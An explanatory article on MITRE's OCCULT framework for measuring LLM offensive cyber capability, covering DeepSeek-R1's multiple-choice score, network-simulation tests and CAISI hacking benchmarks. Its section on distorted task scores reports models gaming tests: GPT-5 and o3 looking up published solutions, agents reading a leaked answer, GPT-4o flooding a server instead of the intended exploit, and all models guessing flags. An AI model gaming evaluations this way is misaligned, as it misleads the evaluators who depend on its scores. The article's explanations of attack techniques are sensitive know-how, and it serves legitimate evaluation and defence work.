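# MITRE's OCCULT tests of language models for offensive cyber operations, and DeepSeek-R1's score

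## What OCCULT is and what it set out to measure

OCCULT (Offensive Cyber Capability Unified LLM Testing) is a framework for testing how far large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) could help people attack computer networks, or carry out such attacks themselves. It comes from the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit that runs research and development centres for the US government. Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) set out the framework in *OCCULT* and reported that DeepSeek-R1 was the first model they had found to correctly answer more than 90% of the questions in a multiple-choice test of offensive cyber knowledge.

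DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it with open weights in January 2025. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) tested how well it could carry out tasks on its own and found it roughly level with the best models of September 2024.

With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system, and run or alter them. This matters for security because the developer cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines or take those copies back.

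OCCULT is a method for designing tests. The team built three very different tests to show how the method works. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% on one of them, the Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL), not on OCCULT as a whole.

### Offensive operations and the words for them

An offensive cyber operation is a planned sequence of actions to enter, move through and affect someone else's computer network. Attackers usually have to choose a target, get in, work out where they are in the network, obtain more passwords and reach the system they came for, and a mistake at any step can expose them. In passages of the paper that SC Media quoted, the MITRE team called this work "more of an art than a science" and wrote that doing it at scale had historically required highly educated operators, multidisciplinary teams and a well-resourced sponsor.

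Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that the same shortage of skilled labour limits cyber warfare. Analysts can develop targets only so fast, and a team can sustain only so many campaigns at once. (Michael Kouremetis, the first author of the OCCULT paper, also contributed to this one, so it isn't an independent source.) If a model took over even part of that labour, the limit would loosen. OCCULT is an attempt to find out how close models are to doing so.

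To describe what attackers do, the team used ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' goals, called tactics, and the methods they use to reach them, called techniques. The catalogue had 14 tactics in 2024. One is "lateral movement", which means getting from one machine in a network to another. A technique for it is hijacking a remote session that a legitimate user has already opened. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), a set of hacking tasks for AI, has a challenge built on that technique.

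Analysts also use ATT&CK to classify real attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applies it to cases in which attackers used AI for cyber operations. A test that uses ATT&CK's terms therefore lets defenders compare what a model does well with what intruders are known to do.

Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with an AI model than without it. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's researchers looked for uplift in their own model, Llama 3 405B, and described it as "accelerating and upskilling either novice or experienced cyberattackers". Measuring uplift directly requires comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, mention an earlier study by the research organisation RAND that used human participants to measure uplift.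 OCCULT's three tests have no human participants. They measure what a model can do, so inferring uplift from their scores takes a further argument.

### The project and its people

Work on OCCULT began in the spring of 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, an article based on an interview with team members Marissa Dotter and Gianpaolo Russo. Dotter recalled that the first LLMs trained for cyber work were then appearing, some from researchers and some from attackers. She said few evaluations existed of what these models could do or what it would mean if attackers relied on them. MITRE paid for the project from its own research budget, and the team could build on a decade of in-house work on autonomous cyber operations.

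Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne (2024) presented the project in *What Lies Beneath the Surface* at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas, in August 2024. Their slides list eight people, about half working on AI and half on offensive security. Kouremetis, the principal investigator, had led Caldera, MITRE's open-source platform for imitating attackers. He has since moved to Dreadnode, where he builds offensive cyber agents. Dotter works on AI and its security. Dan Martin specializes in red teaming, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weak points.

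The talk already included early results from all three tests. The same eight people wrote the paper, which appeared on 18 February 2025. Its abstract includes DeepSeek-R1's result. The model had come out only in January, so the team could have had it for at most a few weeks before publication.

Dotter and Russo presented OCCULT again on 5 August 2025, at a one-day AI summit just before Black Hat. Russo told Infosecurity Magazine that while they were preparing the talk, there was no publicly documented malware with an LLM built into it, and he worried the audience would think they were "talking sci-fi". Then, in July, Ukraine's national computer emergency team reported such malware, LameHug, which the magazine attributes to the Russian hacking group APT28.

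LameHug contained plain-language descriptions of tasks instead of the usual attack code, so a scanner looking for malicious code in the file would have found none. It sent the descriptions over the internet to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba and ran the commands that came back. Russo still called the operation "fairly primitive" and said his team had built a nearly identical prototype in their lab. Human operators had scripted all the control, and the model only filled in low-level steps. Russo expected that AI would next help make the decisions in attacks, so that one operator could oversee many targets at once.

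At that point, the team planned to test more models in more scenarios and to share papers and tools with other researchers. A year earlier, they had already asked for collaborators and talked about open-sourcing the work.

### What the existing tests left out

The 2024 slides open with the question of whether a given LLM is an offensive cyber threat, and a parody of the answer experts could then give: no, well, maybe, but probably not. The risk might be a "$10 gift card problem" or a "Y2K problem", and nobody had a good way to tell which. By the team's count, the model-sharing site Hugging Face held about 804,000 public language models and 3,500 public "cyber" datasets, far too many for experts to examine by hand. A better way to assess the risk would have to be automatic and repeatable.

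Kouremetis and colleagues listed earlier work by other groups, including the first two versions of Meta's CyberSecEval, tests by Google's Project Zero and by DeepMind, and a University of Illinois study of LLM agents that hack websites. They argued that researchers were not testing models in combination with the knowledge, tools and platforms that attackers use, and that the work lacked a graduated scale from simple help to a real operation. They also argued that a defender would find the analysis "at best unclear, and at worst, nearly incomprehensible", because nothing tied a score to a situation the defender might face. A year later, Dotter similarly described most cyber benchmarks for LLMs as "one-off tests" or as tests of a single kind of task.

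The paper's abstract singles out capture-the-flag tasks, which Kouremetis and colleagues criticise as "all-or-nothing". In these hacking exercises, which began as a way to teach and practise security, a player must recover a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. If a task takes ten steps, a model that completes nine gets the same score as a model that fails at the first, although the more successful model might be of real use to an attacker who could do the last step unaided. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey of benchmarks for AI agents, repeats the criticism and calls such tests simplistic.

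That objection is fair for the scoring but weaker for the exercises themselves. Although the session-hijacking challenge in *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* ends with the model revealing a flag, its designers tied it to a specific ATT&CK technique, so a task of this kind can have the context that the MITRE team found missing. Such a task also requires the model to carry out an action rather than answer questions. The MITRE team knew this mattered. In another passage quoted by SC Media, it wrote that "simply testing knowledge recall or memory is insufficient" in a field as broad as cyber security, and that an operation also calls for perceiving the state of a network, using tools and applying knowledge to new cases. The first result named in the abstract nevertheless comes from a multiple-choice test, which is a little awkward.

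### The three dimensions

OCCULT classifies each test, which the slides call a test case, on three dimensions: the area of offensive capability it covers, how an attacker would use the model, and how much reasoning the model has to supply. Each test case must measure a particular capability in a particular use, and designers can combine any number of them into a benchmark. A single long exercise in a simulated network may cover many test cases. The slides also mark test cases as low, medium or high risk, which gives some indication of how much a result should worry a defender.

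Capability areas follow the tactics in ATT&CK. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* gives lateral movement, credential access (stealing passwords and keys) and privilege escalation (turning an ordinary user's rights into an administrator's) as examples. A model may be good at one and poor at another. If a model were strong only at credential access, for instance, defenders would have reason to look first at how their organisation stores and protects its passwords.

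The use case describes how the work is divided between the model, people and other software. As a knowledge assistant, the model answers questions or drafts material and a human attacker does the rest. In one of the paper's scenarios, as described by SC Media, the AI helps research and prepare a deceptive message that a person then sends. In what the team calls co-orchestration, an attack platform such as Caldera supplies the actions and the model helps decide which to take. As an autonomous operator, the model runs the attack without a person directing it.

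LameHug shows why it helps to keep this dimension separate from the others. By Russo's account, the model controlled nothing, even though its output reached the victim's computer with no human in between. On the MITRE scheme, it would fall well short of an autonomous operator.

Reasoning power is the hardest of the three to define. Cyber Security News breaks it into planning, perceiving the environment, iterating on actions and generalising across tasks. A person who can name every technique in ATT&CK might still fail at each of these. For example, an intruder might control a computer in a company's sales office and want the customer database, which is on a server elsewhere in the building. Planning means working out that the route runs through a third machine that can reach both. Perceiving the environment means reading the output of each command correctly, including output that shows the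 plan was wrong. Iterating means changing or replacing a command that fails. Generalising means doing all this in a network unlike any the intruder has met before.

The dimensions can vary separately, which is the main thing they add to a plain score. Two tests may both concern lateral movement, while one requires the model to recognise a correct description of it and the other requires the model to carry it out, step by step, in a network it has to explore. A high mark means something different in each case. The scheme does not turn a mark into a probability of harm, and the ratings still involve judgement because a test's designers decide how much reasoning it demands.

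The table shows how the August 2024 slides, which predate the paper by six months, appear to rate the three tests on each dimension. Two of its labels are broader than ATT&CK's tactics. "Targeting" is roughly the choice of whom and what to attack, and "operational flow" is the order of steps. BloodHound is a tool that maps attack routes through Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users and computers, and CyberLayer is MITRE's computer network simulator. None of the three tests has a high rating for reasoning power or reaches the autonomous use case. The boundary of that use case is not sharp, though, since the 2025 abstract describes the models in CyberLayer as acting as "offensive agents", which is closer to autonomy than the slides' label suggests.

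| Test | What the model works on | Capability area | Use case | Reasoning power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACTL | Multiple-choice questions about an attack scenario | Operational flow | Knowledge assistant | Low |
| BloodHound equivalency test | Synthetic data about a network's users and computers | Targeting, operational flow | Knowledge assistant | Low |
| CyberLayer | A simulated network in which it chooses actions | Targeting, operational flow | Co-orchestration | Medium |

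## The multiple-choice test and DeepSeek-R1's score

For TACTL, a red-team expert writes a scenario in which someone attacks a network, along with multiple-choice questions set in that scenario. Each question is tagged with the ATT&CK techniques it covers. The text has placeholders for user names and computers' network addresses, which software fills with new values on each run. The model picks an option for each question, and the software checks it against an answer key. Kouremetis and colleagues' 2024 slides show the tests running on Inspect AI, an open-source toolkit for evaluating language models.

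The following question is invented, and probably easier than a real one:

> An intruder controls the computer FIN-114 (address 10.4.7.22) through the account of the user m.okafor, and now wants a list of the other computers on the network. Which ATT&CK technique is this?
>
> A. Phishing
> B. Remote System Discovery
> C. Data Encrypted for Impact
> D. Scheduled Task/Job

The answer is B. It would still be B if, on the next run, the computer were HR-032, its address 172.16.9.41 and the user l.petrov.

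### What the fresh names and addresses prevent

If a test's questions get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may reproduce the right answers without understanding the questions. Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues point out in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* that any public question set runs this risk, and they mention OCCULT's changing variables as a guard against it. The other common guard is to keep the questions private, as the makers of the general knowledge test Humanity's Last Exam do.

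Fresh variables stop a model from matching a question word for word with a stored copy. They protect less against looser recall, because the rest of the sentence stays the same and a language model can recognise a text without an exact match. They don't protect against recall of the underlying fact, because ATT&CK is a public catalogue and anyone who has read its entry on Remote System Discovery can answer the sample question whatever the computer is called.

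A model's training data may even include such facts in multiple-choice form. *RedSage* (2026), a paper on a language model for security work, describes a public benchmark called SECURE, which includes multiple-choice questions made from ATT&CK. So GBHackers' *MITRE Releases OCCULT Framework to Address AI Security Challenges* (2025) goes too far in reporting that the variables force models to apply conceptual knowledge. The variables would do so only if the right answer depended on their values, as in a question asking which of four addresses is on the same local network as FIN-114.

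A test of knowledge should reward knowing the fact, so none of this is a flaw in such a test, but it matters if the score is used as evidence of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was unlikely to be recalling the exact questions from training, because MITRE was still planning to release them when it published the score. The possible exception is any questions the team showed in its 2024 demonstration.

### The two question sets and the scores

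The team reported results on two sets of questions. The shorter set is a single 30-question scenario called "Ground to Crown: The Quest for Domain Dominance". A domain here is a group of users and computers that an organisation manages together, and an intruder who takes it over controls nearly everything in it. In August 2024 the scenario covered all 14 ATT&CK tactics and 46 techniques. Cyber Security News gives 44 techniques for the version in the 2025 paper. Either way, there are more techniques than questions, so some questions must be tagged with several techniques, and one wrong answer can count against more than one.

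The long set has 183 questions. Cyber Security News describes it as an extended benchmark, so it may well contain the short set. If it does, a model's scores on the two sets are not independent evidence.

The abstract by Kouremetis and colleagues gives DeepSeek-R1's score only as over 90%. The exact figure of 91.8% on the long set comes from two trade-press articles, in Cyber Security News and GBHackers. The other scores in the table come from Cyber Security News alone. The last three columns are calculated from the reported scores, and the last one assumes four options per question.

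| Model | Question set | Reported score | Correct answers | 95% interval | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Long | 91.8% | 168 of 183 | 87–95% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | Long | 85.2% | 156 of 183 | 79–90% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Short | 100% | 30 of 30 | 88–100% | 100% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Short | 60% | 18 of 30 | 41–77% | 47% |

GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from May 2024, and Mixtral 8x22B is an open-weight model that the French company Mistral released a month earlier. The Mixtral figure is the least certain of the four because GBHackers also reports 60% for this model, but as its accuracy on the simpler tasks of the BloodHound equivalency test. The two reports could both be true, but it seems more likely that one of the articles attached the number to the wrong test. GBHackers also says, without giving figures, that Meta's Llama 3.1 came close behind DeepSeek-R1 on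 the long set, as GPT-4o did.

In the 2024 slides, Kouremetis and colleagues reported that the models they had then tested answered 70% of the Ground to Crown questions correctly on average. DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% six months later, but the 30-point difference doesn't measure how much models improved, because the 70% is an average across several models, DeepSeek-R1 was the best model tested, and the team seems to have revised the questions in between. On the long set, which offers a fairer comparison, DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o, which was eight months older, by 6.6 points.

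### Where models did worst

In 2024 the models did well on questions about gathering information on a victim's network, hiding an attacker's communications in ordinary traffic such as web browsing, and using a computer's task scheduler to run malicious programs. They did badly on questions about brute force (guessing passwords) and finding out which groups of users hold which permissions.

Password guessing was still a weak point in the long set. Cyber Security News reports that models averaged below 50% on password spraying and Kerberoasting. In password spraying, an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts, so that no account locks after too many failures. Kerberoasting exploits the login system of Windows networks. An ordinary user can request a ticket for a service, and the network encrypts part of that ticket with a key derived from the service account's password. The attacker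 then tries to guess the password offline.

Both techniques are old and well documented, so a lack of public information is an unlikely explanation. The questions may have depended on details, or the wrong options may have been unusually plausible. There may also have been very few questions. The 2024 chart of results by technique appears to count at most seven answers for any one technique, and with so few, one badly worded question can make a technique look hard.

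### Running times

Cyber Security News reports that DeepSeek-R1 took 31 minutes and GPT-4o took 8 seconds, but doesn't make clear what the models did in that time. DeepSeek-R1 spent about 10 seconds on each question if the figure covers the whole long set of 183 questions, or about a minute on each if it covers the short set. The figure is very unlikely to be the time for one question, because 183 questions at 31 minutes each would take nearly four days.

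DeepSeek-R1 took longer partly because it writes out its reasoning before it answers, which GPT-4o does not do. Running time also depends on the hardware and on how many questions the system sends at once. GPT-4o could hardly have answered even 30 questions one after another in 8 seconds, so the team probably sent them in parallel. The two times are therefore a poor guide to how long a user would wait for either model to answer.

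### How much the scores can bear

DeepSeek-R1 scored above 90% on these 183 questions, but it is less certain that it would do so on other questions of the same kind. If the 183 questions were a random sample from a large pool, 168 correct answers would be compatible with a true rate of about 87% to 95%. With 2,000 questions, the same percentage would have a margin of about one point either way instead of four. According to *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which combines several security tests, the question set SecEval has over 2,000 questions and CyberMetric has about 10,000. However, the makers of such large sets often have a language model generate the questions, whereas an expert wrote TACTL's.

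Running the 183 questions ten times with new names and addresses would be a useful measure of how consistently a model answers, but it would still cover only 183 pieces of knowledge.

DeepSeek-R1 answered 12 more questions correctly than GPT-4o, a lead of 6.6 points. The standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by chance, is about 2.0 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.6 for GPT-4o. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of 2.0² + 2.6², or about 3.3 points. The lead is therefore about two standard errors, roughly the conventional threshold for ruling out chance.

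But the scores aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions. The comparison depends on the questions that only one of them got right. If GPT-4o missed all 15 questions that DeepSeek-R1 missed and 12 more, only those 12 count, all in DeepSeek-R1's favour, and its lead is about 3.5 standard errors. If the two models never missed the same question, 42 count, 27 in DeepSeek-R1's favour and 15 in GPT-4o's, and the lead is only 1.9 standard errors. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so the actual figure is probably between these two, and DeepSeek-R1 probably knew more of this material than GPT-4o.

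A perfect score on the short set is consistent with a true rate well below 100%. A model with a true rate of 88% would get all 30 questions right about once in 40 attempts, which puts 88% at about the lower limit of a 95% interval. A model with DeepSeek-R1's rate on the long set would do it about once in 13 attempts. Thirty questions are still enough to distinguish DeepSeek-R1 from Mixtral 8x22B, if Mixtral's 60% score is from this test.

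All these calculations assume that the questions are a random sample, but an expert chose them, and questions from one scenario share a setting and a subject. This is a common weakness. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) describes MEQA, a framework for judging question-and-answer benchmarks in cyber security. MEQA's developers found that existing benchmarks represented the field poorly and gave statistically unstable results.

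### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing still gets some multiple-choice questions right. Suppose it knows the answer to a share *K* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, with *n* options each. Its expected score is then

score = *K* + (1 − *K*)/*n*

and solving for *K* gives

*K* = (score − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*).

The correction for guessing depends on the number of options. *RedSage* notes that CyberMetric's questions have four. If TACTL's do too, DeepSeek-R1's 91.8% becomes (0.918 − 0.25)/0.75, or 89%. Lower scores drop more. Mixtral's 60% falls to 47%, and the 70% average from 2024 falls to 60%. An average below 50% on password spraying would mean that the models knew the answer less than a third of the time.

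The formula is crude because it treats knowledge as all or nothing, which it rarely is. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, and the formula then credits it with fully knowing some answers it only partly knows. A well-written wrong option can also mislead a half-informed model into scoring below chance.

### Release and repetition

MITRE has talked about open-sourcing its work since 2024, and both trade-press articles reported that the team would release its test cases. In August 2025, Infosecurity Magazine still listed sharing tools as a plan. There is no sign of a public release. The paper by Kouremetis and colleagues has a page on Hugging Face, where researchers often post such material, but the page links to no dataset. That is weak evidence, since MITRE could have published the questions elsewhere.

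No one appears to have repeated the test independently either. Other researchers mention OCCULT without running it. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) describes it as a multiple-choice benchmark, although only one of its three tests is multiple-choice. The paper uses CyberMetric and a general computer-security quiz for its own comparisons. *MiST* (2026), which trains language models for security work, also tests them on public question sets, such as SECURE and SecEval. DeepSeek-R1's score therefore rests on one team's run of its own unpublished questions. Because the model's weights are public, anyone with the questions and enough computing power could check the score.

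### Knowledge tests in 2026

A score above 90% on a security quiz was notable in February 2025 but is now ordinary, at least for general questions. Keppler and colleagues found that leading models scored at or near 100% on both quizzes they used for comparison, so those quizzes can no longer show which of these models knows more.

Their own benchmark has 437 questions from exams for professional certificates. A model sees five worked examples first, and it must choose every correct option and no wrong one. The standard for human performance is 80%, a typical pass mark for such exams. The top models reliably passed on questions about Cisco networking, which are fairly general. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed on questions about an international standard for the security of industrial control systems, with 81%. That set has only 53 questions, so the 95% interval is roughly 70% to 90% and the pass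 could be luck. No model scored higher than 62.4% on questions about configuring the products of one security company, Fortinet.

Keppler and colleagues suggest that models are trained on plenty of general security knowledge but few product manuals and formal standards. Their questions come from free exam-preparation websites, so the training data may have included the exact questions. That would raise scores, which makes the high scores less trustworthy than the low ones. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the newest, so current models may do better.

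They also made a harder version by removing every question that at least two of three small models could answer, about half the total. The best models' scores dropped only a little, but the scores of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model not used in the filtering, fell by 25 points. Many of the original questions were evidently too easy to tell strong models from weak ones. Nobody has published a similar check of TACTL, so it is hard to know how many of DeepSeek-R1's 168 correct answers a much weaker model would also have given.

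Developers still use knowledge tests, mostly as a first step. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) begins its assessment of offensive cyber skills with automated tests of theoretical knowledge and practical hacking, then moves to more realistic environments.

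## Tests in which the model has to act

OCCULT's other two tests, the BloodHound equivalency test and CyberLayer, come closer to an intruder's work than TACTL does.

### Reading a network: the BloodHound equivalency test

Someone who breaks into a Windows network can usually learn a lot from Active Directory, such as which groups a user belongs to and which computers that user may log in to. BloodHound stores this information as a graph, with users, computers and groups as nodes and their relationships as links. It comes with ready-made queries for what attackers often look for. The test checks whether a language model can answer the same queries just by reading the data.

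A program generates a random, fictional directory. BloodHound runs a query on it, and the model gets the same data as text and the query in plain English, for example a request for the groups that high-value targets belong to. The score depends on how many nodes the model's answer shares with BloodHound's, which counts as correct. In 2024, Kouremetis and colleagues ran each model through 12 queries three times. The text supplied with each query averaged about 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

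Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta had then released, found 52.5% of the high-value targets, according to Cyber Security News. It scored 35% on a query for the users vulnerable to Kerberoasting who have the most privileges. That query is harder because the model has to identify the vulnerable accounts and then trace what each one controls, often through nested groups.

Counting shared nodes can overstate a model's performance. If BloodHound's answer has 20 accounts and the model lists 200, including those 20, the model has found every correct account but given the attacker 180 false leads. A fair score would have to penalize wrong entries, but in 2024 the team described only the count of shared nodes.

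The scores are also a poor guide to what an attacker could do, because BloodHound is open-source and gives exact answers. Anyone who had the data would run the tool, and so would a model with command-line access. Infosecurity Magazine reported that by August 2025 the team had added BloodHound to its test environment. The test is more useful as a measure of how reliably a model can pick facts out of a long, monotonous text, which an intruder has to do all the time.

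### Moving through a network: CyberLayer

CyberLayer can simulate anything from a small part of one office network to several companies, each with its own users, files and firewall rules. The model chooses from more than 60 actions based on real tools, sees roughly what a real terminal would show, and chooses again. The simulator records every event, so the team can count the model's actions and the events a defender might have noticed.

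The reported results come from a scenario that imitates a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. The small version from 2024 had eight computers, divided between a sales department and a data centre. The model started on one computer and had to reach another without being told how. The team ran each model 15 times.

In the 2025 results, Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller Meta model, reached its goal in 8 steps and left 32 traces, meaning records or files that a defender could find. Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, took 34 steps and left 200 traces. Those figures are from Cyber Security News. GBHackers reports that an agent choosing actions at random took 130 steps. Command R+ left more traces than Llama mainly because it took more steps, though it also left more per step, about six compared with four.

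An agent that picks actions at random can eventually reach the goal because the simulator supplies each action as a ready-made command. Random typing in a real terminal would achieve nothing. CyberLayer therefore mostly measures how well a model chooses between actions, and much less whether it could produce them by itself.

Real attackers can give a model similar help. Researchers at Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University built a toolkit called Incalmo, which turns a model's general instructions into exact commands. The models they tested almost always failed on a set of ten test networks without Incalmo, but fully succeeded on five of them with it.

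Cyber Security News reports that all the models in CyberLayer set off three to five times as many alerts as human operators, but doesn't explain who the humans were or how the team compared them with the models. Simulated networks can also let attacks succeed that would fail in a real company. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) gives the example of a simulation that never locks an account after repeated wrong passwords, so an agent can keep guessing. MITRE wants CyberLayer to match live networks closely enough for results to carry over, but the team has yet to demonstrate that it does.

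MITRE probably didn't run DeepSeek-R1 on either of these tests. In their abstract, Kouremetis and colleagues mention the model only in connection with TACTL and credit the progress in CyberLayer to the Llama and Mixtral families. The two trade-press articles give no DeepSeek-R1 score for the other tests. The model was also only weeks old, and it was slow, a serious drawback in a test that calls on the model at every step of every run.

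### DeepSeek-R1 on hacking tasks

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested the original DeepSeek-R1 on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past competitions for human hackers. In CVE-Bench, the model has to write an attack that exploits a known software flaw. To show that it works, the attack must cause a specific effect on a server running the software, such as creating a certain file. CAISI uses its own version of CVE-Bench, which includes some private tasks and appears to have 15 tasks in total.

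In both benchmarks the model works as an agent that can use a command line and write Python programs. Software passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, and repeats this until the model succeeds or runs out of budget.

The table shows CAISI's results alongside the same models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge. R1-0528 is an update of DeepSeek-R1, and gpt-oss is OpenAI's open-weight model.

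| Model | Released | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 87.5% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 89.0% | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 89.0% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 85.5% | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 90.2% | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 89.8% | 73.5% | 65.6% |

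DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.3 points below GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and 57 points below it on Cybench. The MMLU-Pro gap might be smaller partly because scores near 90% have little room to rise, but GPT-5's lead is still much larger on Cybench when measured in odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5's odds of success were 1.3 times DeepSeek-R1's on MMLU-Pro and 14 times DeepSeek-R1's on Cybench.

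GPT-5 came out seven months after DeepSeek-R1, so comparing the two doesn't show how good DeepSeek-R1 was for its time. The other rows are more useful for comparing knowledge with action. DeepSeek's May update raised the model's score on MMLU-Pro, the knowledge test, by 1.5 points and more than doubled its Cybench score. Compared with DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss scored slightly lower on MMLU-Pro but solved about three times as many Cybench tasks. MMLU-Pro doesn't test offensive cyber knowledge, and nobody has published TACTL scores for all these models, but it is hard to see why TACTL would predict hacking ability much better.

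With 40 tasks, chance can't explain a gap of 57 points. The CVE-Bench figures are much less certain. If the test has 15 tasks, DeepSeek-R1's score amounts to 4 of them, with a standard error of about 11 points.

CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced the DeepSeek tests in September 2025, quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI's knowledge scores put DeepSeek almost level with the American models, which would be unlikely if CAISI had simply run the Chinese models badly. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and the Cybench tasks to check.

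### What can distort task scores

A model can pass a hacking task without the skill the task is meant to measure. In late 2025 CAISI searched its own test logs for such cases, using a language model to flag suspicious ones and people to confirm them. Competitors have published solutions to many Cybench tasks, and CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 looked up a solution online and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. It found none for DeepSeek-R1. Agents had also found the answer to one task in a configuration file, where somebody had left it by accident.

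In CVE-Bench, several models caused the required effect without using the intended flaw. One task called for exploiting a bug to make a server hang, but GPT-4o instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding. Such results overstate a model's skill at exploiting software, although flooding would work just as well for an attacker who only wanted the server offline.

Excluding these cases would change the comparison only slightly. Even if each of the three answers GPT-5 found online had counted as a whole task, removing them would lower its Cybench score by 7.5 points. Most attempts to cheat failed. Every model, including DeepSeek-R1, tried to guess flags on at least one Cybench task, and none guessed correctly.

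Other faults make scores too low. An agent's performance depends on the software around the model, as Incalmo shows, and testers rarely have time to find the best set-up. METR spent about one working day per model on this when it tested DeepSeek-R1 and several other models on general tasks, and it warned that the models might perform much better with a better set-up. The same could be true of CAISI's tests, so 16.7% is best read as DeepSeek-R1's score with an ordinary set-up, which a determined attacker might improve on.

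### Why answering and acting come apart

A multiple-choice question describes the situation and includes the correct answer among its options. An agent has to discover the situation by running commands, notice what matters in their output, and then write the next command exactly.

Mistakes also add up. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, each succeeds 91.8% of the time (DeepSeek-R1's score on the long TACTL set), and a single failure ends the attempt. The chance that all ten succeed is

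0.918¹⁰ ≈ 0.425

or about 42%. The same arithmetic turns small differences between models into large ones. If every Cybench task took ten such steps, DeepSeek-R1's 16.7% would mean that it succeeded at 84% of individual steps, and GPT-5's 73.5% would mean 97%.

This calculation is only an illustration, because the share of questions a model answers correctly is not its chance of carrying out a step, and agents can usually try again. If the model can retry each step once with the same chance of success, its chance of completing all ten rises from 42% to 93%. The steps also aren't independent. A model that has misunderstood the network will probably fail on the second try too, while one that has understood it may complete every step. In the extreme case where the steps all succeed or fail together, the chance of completing all ten is 91.8%, the same as for a single step. In a real attack, each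 retry also leaves more traces, which can make detection more likely.

### Open-weight models since DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's newer models are much better at tasks that require them to act, but so are their rivals. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. CAISI used a standard agent from Inspect, the toolkit that MITRE also used, and gave each model the same token budget. V4 Pro scored 32% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

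The 32% is an estimate, because CAISI has results for V4 Pro on only some of the challenges. It filled in the rest with a statistical model that gives each AI model an ability *θ* and each challenge a difficulty *δ*, and puts the chance of success at

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the two models' scores were again much closer, at 90% and 96%. Another open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on those questions, at 91%, but it solved 39% of the CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges, while Opus solved 48%.

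Evaluators often measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months, by how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight model does now. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In its own tests, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

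AISI found the shorter gap on 70 narrow tasks and the longer one on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. This is consistent with small weaknesses adding up over a long attack, but AISI had fewer long exercises than short ones and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it planned badly. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms.

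The most recent estimate for cyber tasks is from October 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on an index from the research group Epoch AI, and the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. The 6-7 month estimate is higher than AISI's lower bound, but the two estimates come from different tests, so the difference doesn't show that the gap has widened since the summer.

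It is also unclear whether open-weight models are further behind on hacking than on other things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the general gap at 93 days in early December, which would suggest that they are further behind on hacking. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber.

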